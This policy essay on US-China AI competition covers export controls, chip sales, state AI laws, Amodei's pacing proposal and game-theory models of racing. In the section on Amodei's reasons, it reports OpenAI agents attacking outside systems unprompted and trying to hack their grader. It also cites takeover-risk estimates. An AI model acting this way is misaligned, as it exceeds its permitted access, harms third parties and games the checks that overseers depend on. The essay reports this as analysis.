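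Trump's decision also had motives that had little to do with AI strategy. It followed trade negotiations with Beijing and months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The government also collects 25% of the sale price, a charge some commentators consider an illegal licence fee. In November 2025, as part of the same trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had suspended for one year a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. A government convinced that AGI would decide everything would have been reluctant to offer such controls in trade talks. Those talks and the lobbying were already pushing Trump towards the decision, and the market-share argument gave him a respectable way to justify it.

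Winning the Chinese market also requires Beijing's cooperation. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because the Chinese government would not let companies buy them (Eye on China, *Where Are They Now*). Kessler told Congress in July that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

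By November about 600,000 H200s had accumulated in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Together, those chips have roughly seven times the estimated computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. Several major internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Chinese companies clearly wanted more, since sellers on the unofficial market were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier.

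McGuire had warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. By May Washington had approved fewer than a third of that number, and Beijing then kept most of them out. McGuire also thought China had refused the weaker H20 earlier as a way to negotiate for better chips. Beijing kept its restrictions after Washington offered the better H200, which counts against this view, though Beijing may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

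Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, but did not say why. By then, US permission to sell the chips there had produced some revenue but very little market share.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were unable to import. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

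On 16 November BIS moved to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100s, less than 1% of the estimate for Horinger. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

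BIS also required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies that report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. BIS also exempted computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site or social network shows its users. It was evidently more concerned about Chinese companies training powerful models than about their business in general.

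The rule makes more sense as part of a race to AGI than a race for customers, because exporting the American stack involves filling Malaysian data centres with Nvidia chips. The rule formally rescinded Biden's Diffusion Rule, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) presents it as a sequel. It is a narrower version of the Biden policy that Trump's officials had rejected.

American policy was also inconsistent about which kind of access was more dangerous. A data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer who rents its chips, but nobody can take back a chip sold to a company in Shenzhen. Anyone who wants to deny China computing power should therefore worry more about sales than rentals. The administration tightened the rules on rentals while continuing to consider H200 sales. However, rentals had no equivalent of the H200 volume limit and gave Chinese companies access to newer chips.

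A scandal probably affected the timing of the rule. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), The New York Times reported in October that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped China get restricted chips. Huang resigned four days before the rule appeared, then got his job back after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

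Lawyers had expected the rule for some time, though, and BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed its drafting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI. His view may well have shaped the rule, and the scandal made it harder for Nvidia to oppose it.

Congress is likely to go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict more chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips end up. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a campaign, with White House backing,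 to remove a milder measure that would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips. The measure's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million on lobbying against it.

### Whether the controls widened the gap

Those who say the chip controls are working and those who say the controls have created a competitor both have good figures, partly because they measure different things. McGuire compares American and Chinese chips. In late 2025 the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and company plans implied a gap of 17 times by the second half of 2027. He attributes the gap largely to controls on chipmaking tools, which have kept China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, at the level of technology Nvidia last used for the A100. He expected Huawei's total output of computing power to fall further behind Nvidia's each year, even on generous assumptions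 about how many chips Huawei could make.

Critics of the export controls point to China's progress in replacing foreign products. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have mainly sped up the use of Chinese chips and equipment. Eye on China reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95% to under 60%.

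A country can become more self-sufficient while falling further behind. Suppose it imports 90 chips and makes 10. If controls cut its imports to 30 and its own output doubles to 20, self-sufficiency rises from 10% to 40%, but the country has half as many chips as before. This example exaggerates the effect, because China's supply has grown. Still, domestic producers' share of the Chinese market doesn't measure the size or power of the country's chip supply.

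Part of Huawei's growth also came from evading the controls. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. Beijing was also spending heavily on chips well before 2022, so it is hard to know how much of the later progress would have happened without the controls. They probably helped Chinese chipmakers most by giving private companies a reason to buy Chinese chips they would otherwise have ignored.

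Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, makes the best historical case against chip controls. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, to keep the technology from China's military. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American rules. He sees the same thing happening with Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But American chip technology is much harder to replace, because the allied countries that make the best chips and chipmaking tools now have controls of their own, while satellite buyers could turn to capable suppliers in allied countries.

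Export controls have held back China's AI models less than its supply of chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have left Chinese companies with less computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still released a competitive model at a much lower price. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening controls. Epoch's estimates suggest it changed little, with smuggling, rented chips and distillation making up for some of the growing gap in chips. Chinese developers might have caught up completely without the controls, though there is no way to test this.

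The harm to American companies is also uncertain. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no damage to innovation, but also Nvidia's warning that one set of restrictions would cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, Miller says he thinks restrictions on chipmaking tools have significantly slowed China's chip industry, while the controls overall have had mixed results. His assessment seems about right, and both views of the AI race recommend the restrictions on chipmaking tools.

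### The AI Action Plan and the case against state laws

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 combines the two views. It seeks global dominance by exporting complete packages of American technology to allies, and supports open-weight models. It also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and wider controls on chipmaking equipment, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). At home, it aims to remove regulation, discourage state AI laws, get the government to buy more AI and speed up the construction of data centres, which would help whether the race is for AGI or for customers, and even if there is no race.

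The plan's hostility to regulation does not follow easily from the beliefs behind it. A safety test that delays a model by two months could matter a great deal if AGI is near and two months decide the contest. The delay would matter much less if, as Sacks and Krishnan have argued, AGI is not imminent. Anthropic, which expects transformative AI by 2028, has come to support binding tests before release. In this debate, many of the people most worried about losing a few months want more rules than those who are least worried.

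Opponents of state AI laws were citing competition with China before the Action Plan existed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The warnings about China may have helped create pressure for the veto, but his main stated objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was.

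The technology industry's political spending grew in 2025. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched the political fund Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two political funds of its own. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

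Several states passed laws anyway. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028. California has separate rules for companion chatbots, including protections for minors and procedures for users at risk of suicide.

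Industry may still have influenced what passed. SB 53 is less strict than SB 1047, which would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. It is also hard to judge the effect of the spending from the Democrats' large victories in the November 2026 elections, because Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily in the choices of more than half of voters. If the poll is right, voters now weigh warnings about China against their concerns about AI at home.

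The argument against a patchwork of state rules has some merit even apart from competition with China. A company that must follow 20 different reporting rules may spend more on lawyers without making anything safer. But a single federal law would solve that problem, so the argument supports replacing state rules with national ones rather than having no rules. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill to override only state laws weaker than the bill, according to Politico.

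The Trump administration has also restricted American AI in ways that seem to contradict its own arguments against regulation. On 12 June 2026 BIS ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its best models, citing a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that the order required a licence for access by any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. BIS later reversed its decision on Fable 5, one of the two models.

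The danger of hacking was a plausible reason for acting quickly, but the order was a serious mistake if the aim was to sell American AI to the world. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese company Z.ai released a new open-weight model the next day, advertising access without borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, but the order greatly helped the company market it. They also say that the order barred most engineers at American laboratories from using their employers' models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That claim is overstated, since many of those engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom American export law does not treat as foreign.

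### China's rules for its own AI industry

Chinese regulators issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, although Americans who warn about regulation often assume that Chinese companies face few rules. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model with the Cyberspace Administration. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025. Companies must also label AI-generated content.

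China's experience is good evidence that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving AI industry. It is weaker evidence about how much testing for catastrophic risks would slow the industry, because much of the Chinese review concerns political content. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, says that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

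China's content rules come from the Communist Party's desire for political control rather than from either view of the AI race. A government that cared only about diffusion, or one racing to AGI, would let companies release chatbots without this review. The party censored newspapers and websites long before chatbots existed, and it accepts slower adoption to keep that control. The 2023 measures mainly cover services for the public, so companies have more freedom with tools that a factory uses internally, where the party sees less danger.

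On 3 November 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The State Council had listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no law followed, so this promise may also take years to produce one. Still, the promise makes it harder to argue that American AI rules would restrain only the United States.

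### Open models and the October draft

China's support for open-weight models follows more naturally from a race for adoption. Beijing encouraged open collaboration in its 2015 Internet Plus plan, made open source part of its digital strategy in the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025, and called for a thriving open-source ecosystem in its AI Plus initiative. Jin and colleagues find three aims in these documents: attracting developers, setting common standards and relying less on foreign technology. Xi Jinping called for more open-source development at the World AI Conference in July 2026.

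The American controls may have strengthened this policy, but they did not create it. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers made their own copies of language-model projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, around major American policy announcements. Projects associated with China gained an average of 0.143 extra copies a week, or about one every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around chip controls. They describe this as an association, not proof of cause, and interest in language models was also growing quickly for other reasons, such as the release of ChatGPT.

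In October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of some of the same technology. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on especially sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence.

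ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

- **Training:** it took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.
- **Size:** it has at least two trillion parameters.
- **Performance:** it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as ability, use or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reads the draft more narrowly, as covering only models trained on data that could endanger security or stability if leaked. The draft's threshold for training compute matches one in Biden's Diffusion Rule. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by October, when the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the size threshold.

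The exemptions leave most of the open-weight policy in place. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the controls would not cover technology that is already public, and that exports connected with open-source development could go ahead once registered. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports the ministry's position that the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country.

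The draft also affects who can own Chinese technology. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence. Beijing used the same method in 2020, when it added algorithms to the list after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. Protecting valuable companies from foreign buyers makes sense whether or not AGI is close, so the draft is poor evidence that Beijing has adopted the single-race view.

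It would still make such a change easier. Even if officials approved open releases automatically, they would have a register of what companies were sending abroad and could later start refusing approval. Companies now have a reason to publish their largest models before the final list takes effect.

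## Why a country that believes in one race is reluctant to slow down

Export controls can slow a rival, but they don't determine how fast the leading country's own companies should go. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on those companies to slow down, though he had previously thought they couldn't. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead of a slower America "absolutely correct". In January 2026, he said in Davos that companies could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). He still thinks China must not get ahead, so his proposal is a good test of how much caution the single-race view allows.

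### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

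His remedy is pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. It has three steps, which may overlap:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each leading company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid some of this, so they would need help from governments.
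3. **Global coordination:** democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that American companies' lead over authoritarian regimes limits how much democracies can slow down. If American companies slowed down by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He thinks China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", and recommends tighter chip controls and better protection against the theft of model weights. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

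Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But it proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies an early version of the limit to itself.

### What Altman, Musk, Trump and Beijing said

Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. On 13 September he added that companies needn't wait for new laws or an exemption from competition rules. OpenAI had recently paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that Altman also stressed that pacing did not mean stopping.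 Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." In these statements, neither man agreed to a particular speed, and admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than training more slowly.

Trump refused, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. In the same remarks, he said that he wanted to keep America's lead and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

An editorial in Global Times, a Chinese state-backed tabloid, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). It argued that Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global AI governance. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* wrongly attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping. Global Times belongs to the party newspaper *People's Daily*, so the editorial is a reasonable guide to what the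 party will tolerate in print, but it isn't a statement by Xi.

The government did respond, but reports differ on which ministry. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry as calling the essay "further proof" that the United States seeks technological hegemony. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering. Both ministries may have spoken, or one of the reports may be wrong.

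The Chinese criticism includes a serious argument. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) summarises the editorial's view that the plan is to strangle China's progress first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objects that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. From Beijing's perspective, an agreement reached after several more years of chip controls would mean accepting permanent second place.

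American critics suspected commercial motives. The investor Michael Burry said that a slowdown would benefit the established companies just as competition was "coming up fast". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of a company that is winning and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic would lose if only the leaders slowed down, because their competitors would catch up. Burry's objection better fits the parts of the plan that would benefit Anthropic, which are limits that also bind its followers and chip controls that hold back its Chinese competitors.

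### Slowing down as arithmetic

Amodei's limit is easiest to understand with numbers. Suppose that the American lead is eight months, a little more than most late-2026 estimates for released models. Count progress in months, where one month is what the leader achieves in a month at full speed. Then:

new lead = old lead + duration × (leader's speed − rival's speed)

The cases below are illustrative and last 12 months.

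| Illustrative case | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 12 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Leader at half speed, rival at full speed | 6 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| Leader at half speed, rival at three-quarters speed | 6 months | 9 months | 5 months |

If the leader slows down and the rival makes all its own discoveries, the rival keeps going at full speed and the lead falls from eight months to two. But a rival that partly depends on copying also slows down, because it has less to copy. If it drops to three-quarters of its full speed, the lead falls only to five months.

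In both slowdowns, the leader takes a year to do six months' work, so it gains six months for safety research. Against an independent rival, it loses six months of its lead, which is exactly Amodei's rule that a country can slow down only by as much as it leads. It loses only three months against the copying rival, so an eight-month lead would allow 16 extra months.

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If the rival doesn't slow down in response, a leader that is eight months ahead would lose its whole lead before gaining even one extra year. If the rival slows to three-quarters speed, gaining one year would reduce the lead by six months, leaving the leader still ahead, but gaining two would require a lead of more than 12 months.

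The assumption about copying has some support. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because China relies on distilling American models and using American algorithms. That implies that China would average between one-third and two-thirds of its current speed during that year. If the United States instead slowed to half speed, China would still have something to copy, so three-quarters seems plausible for its speed, but is only a guess. The estimates behind it come from a group that favours slowing down.

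*America First* also speculates, by its own description, that coordination between American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere. It adds that companies could delay releasing new capabilities while slowing their internal research much less. That would protect the lead but do little about Amodei's first concern, since a laboratory can automate its own research without releasing anything.

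Because of the risk of theft, a slowdown could set the United States back even less. AI Futures Project shares Aschenbrenner's worry that China could steal advanced American models. It adds that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it mattered.

The leader in the table is also a single actor, whereas the United States has several laboratories. If Anthropic worked at half speed and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would lose ground to OpenAI, but the country's lead would hardly change. AI Futures Project suggests legal minimums for every leading company, such as 70% of compute for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave only 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish most of their safety research, so that any company that disguised other research as safety work would be giving it to competitors.

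### How large a lead is enough

Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, "How far ahead is far ahead?" No one she spoke to seemed to have a clear answer. In practice, she concludes, a larger lead is always better. The condition for slowing down is then never met, because any lead could be larger. Worse, one way to enlarge the lead is to push recursive self-improvement harder, which is what Amodei wants to slow.

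This objection doesn't apply to Amodei's limit on its own. The limit sets a maximum, so a country that is eight months ahead may start slowing today. The problem arises when the limit is combined with his demand for the largest possible lead, because slowing down reduces the lead. Anthropic's paper on 2028 called for a lead of 12 to 24 months, but wanting a lead of that size doesn't commit a country to slowing down once it has one.

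Qian thinks the real obstacle to slowing down is anxiety. Chinese models have consistently tested months behind American ones, yet people keep saying that China is catching up, and they cite advantages that have little effect on the frontier. One is the extra training data that China's surveillance is supposed to give its laboratories, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share what they collect. Raw text also matters less than it used to. She cites an estimate that initial training on such text took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 7% by late 2026. She argues that a slowdown of a year or so would not let China turn its data, engineers or electricity into a lead.

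The best reply, from AI Futures Project, is that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The government could set a minimum lead at which to stop slowing down, without having to decide in advance what lead would be safe forever. If the United States had an eight-month lead and planned to resume full speed when it fell to three months, it could work at half speed for 10 months against a rival that stayed at full speed, or for 20 months against one that slowed to three-quarters speed.

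This is a good answer if the government can see the rival coming and restart quickly. Chinese laboratories tend to release their models soon after training them, which makes their progress easier to see. Restarting quickly is harder because a large training run takes months, and a three-month reserve might be too small in a fast intelligence explosion. The anxiety Qian describes could also lead officials to trigger the rule too early because of one impressive Chinese model, unless they had already chosen how to measure the lead.

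*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. In an example from AI Futures Project, which the group strongly warns is uncertain, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and strict American rules cut this to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. On those numbers the slowdown is clearly worthwhile, but the remaining risk is still terrible, so the group would much prefer an international agreement that could provide years of extra time.

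### The choice as a two-player game

An agreement would have to suit both governments. Suppose each can either slow down or race. The illustrative tables below rank the four possible outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking listed first.

If each side values winning above all:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
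| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China slows (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China is in the same position, so both race and end up with 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a government that was certain its rival would slow down would still do better by racing.

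If both sides think that racing endangers everyone:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now each country wants to slow down if the other does, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. The outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to slow down. If we treat the rankings as amounts, the United States should slow down when it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. At 60%, slowing down is worth 2.8 on average and racing 2.6. At 40%, slowing down is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4.

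If China cares little about being first but the United States still wants the prize:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States races** | 4, 2 | 2, 1 |

China slows down regardless of what the United States does, but the United States still races because an uninterested rival makes dominance easier to achieve. Suppose an American official who wants dominance reads Beijing's plans and realizes that China mostly wants better factories. The official now understands China better but still has the same reason to race.

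The correction would matter a great deal to someone who races only out of fear. In the stag hunt, an American government that learned China was likely to hold back would hold back too. Amodei gives fear of a Chinese lead as his main reason for limiting a slowdown, so better information about China ought to change his advice. Trump's slogan sounds more like a wish for the prize than fear. Companies also want customers and investment, which they would pursue even if China had no AI industry.

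*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models handle such dilemmas, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The same two governments may be playing both games at once, so they could fail to agree on how fast to develop AI and still agree on how to test it.

Amodei ranks possible agreements by similar logic. Kumari reports that he starts with bans on certain dangerous uses, then considers testing for acute risks, a global standards body and perhaps a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A broad agreement to slow AI down is the hardest, because a country could gain so much by cheating. He thinks an agreement needs either strong verification or terms narrow enough that breaking them would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. A narrow agreement lowers the reward for racing while the other side holds back, which can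 turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each country does best by cooperating if the other does.

### From "Racing to the Precipice" to later models

The best-known formal model of an AI race is "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has some capability and chooses how much to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and disaster is more likely the less that team gave up for safety. Suppose one team has a capability of 8 and another has 6. If the weaker team takes no precautions, the stronger can give up just under 2 for safety and still win. This is close to Amodei's rule, but with the lead measured in capability instead of time.

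*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the model as also showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, because teams that know the race is close cut back on safety. Better estimates of the American lead could therefore be dangerous if they showed that the lead was small. But an agreement to slow down needs such information, since neither side can check the other's compliance without it.

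Roussel and colleagues change the model so that each country either races or pauses, and a catastrophe can be worse than losing. They say the original model did not allow uncontrolled AI to be worse for a country than complete subordination to its rival. They assume that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

In a simplified version, two evenly matched countries each choose to race or pause, and one that races always beats one that pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing is worth 0 because the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. Racing alone carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, so it is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is how bad a catastrophe is on the same scale. Pausing together is therefore better than racing alone if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times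 as bad as a safe win is good.

If the loser still gets 0.3, because it can use or copy much of what the winner builds, pausing together is worth 0.65, and *C* needs to be only about 1.3. The less a country believes that the winner takes everything, the less it has to fear AI for a joint pause to make sense. This is the most direct link between the single-race view and reluctance to slow down. But pausing alone is not worthwhile in either case, however large *C* is, because the other country's racing exposes both to the same catastrophe.

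The full model also includes uneven capabilities and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Depending on the values used, both countries pause, both race, or they could do either, according to whether they trust each other. In a fourth outcome, the leader is frightened enough to pause, while the follower sees a chance to overtake and races. Uncertainty favours pausing, since a country that doubts whether anyone can win has less reason to take the risk. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited at present but improving as more people come to fear losing control. Their conclusion depends heavily on how governments value a catastrophe they have never experienced. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

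Experiments suggest that followers may take more risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out a game in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Against a safe opponent, the safe choice earns 1.0 and the unsafe one 2.4. Against an unsafe opponent, they earn 0.6 and 2.0. Whoever has made more progress at the end wins a prize of 100, but each unsafe choice adds to the winner's risk of a setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a race like this responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

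A comfortable lead allows the United States to be careful, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model implies, but it may make China less careful, which is a problem for the policy of widening the lead. Players in an experiment risk very little compared with a government, and a follower that is hopelessly behind may give up, as Aschenbrenner hopes. Still, a catastrophe caused by the follower would harm the leader too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that other countries matter, citing a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It also argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that the secrecy a race encourages would hinder public debate about the risks.

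### Whether talk of a race fulfils itself

In a stag hunt, talk alone could start a race. Suppose both governments would like to slow down, and each thinks there is a 60% chance the other will, which is enough for both to do so. Then American leaders spend a year promising to beat China, Beijing's estimate falls to 40%, and racing becomes its better choice. Americans see China speeding up, conclude that the warnings about China were right, and race too, although neither government's goals have changed. This could not happen in a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would already be racing. Anyone who blames the race on rhetoric therefore assumes that both sides would restrain themselves if they trusted each other.

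There is some evidence that American talk is hardening opinion among Chinese AI researchers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek on the low-level code that makes models run fast and expects AI to match him at this within a year. He wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", and that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post went viral, and the comments on Chinese technology sites were overwhelmingly supportive. Zhang says that Chinese technologists used to think they shared ideals and business sense with their American counterparts, and have been furious to learn that some of those Americans believe they are fighting a new Cold War.

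Liu's post is weaker evidence of a race between countries than it first appears. He joined the "arms race" because other companies would automate his job whether or not he helped, which is a complaint about competition in general. His distrust of Anthropic made him want everyone to have powerful AI, rather than want China to win. Zhang's article documents anger among researchers, which could make it harder for them to cooperate with Americans on safety, but it does not show what the Politburo will decide.

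The effects of American words are also hard to separate from those of American actions. Chip controls would have pushed China towards self-reliance even if American officials had described them neutrally. DeepSeek wanted AGI well before Amodei's essay, and the Chinese state has still not gathered its chips into one large project. So far, money and ambition have driven the race between the two countries' companies more than rhetoric has. The claim that rhetoric will draw the Chinese government into an all-out race is plausible but has not yet been borne out.

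The most serious risk is that a country acts on a mistaken belief about AGI in a way that is hard to undo. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Chinese leaders might do this even if AGI would not bring lasting dominance, as long as they believed the Americans who say it will.

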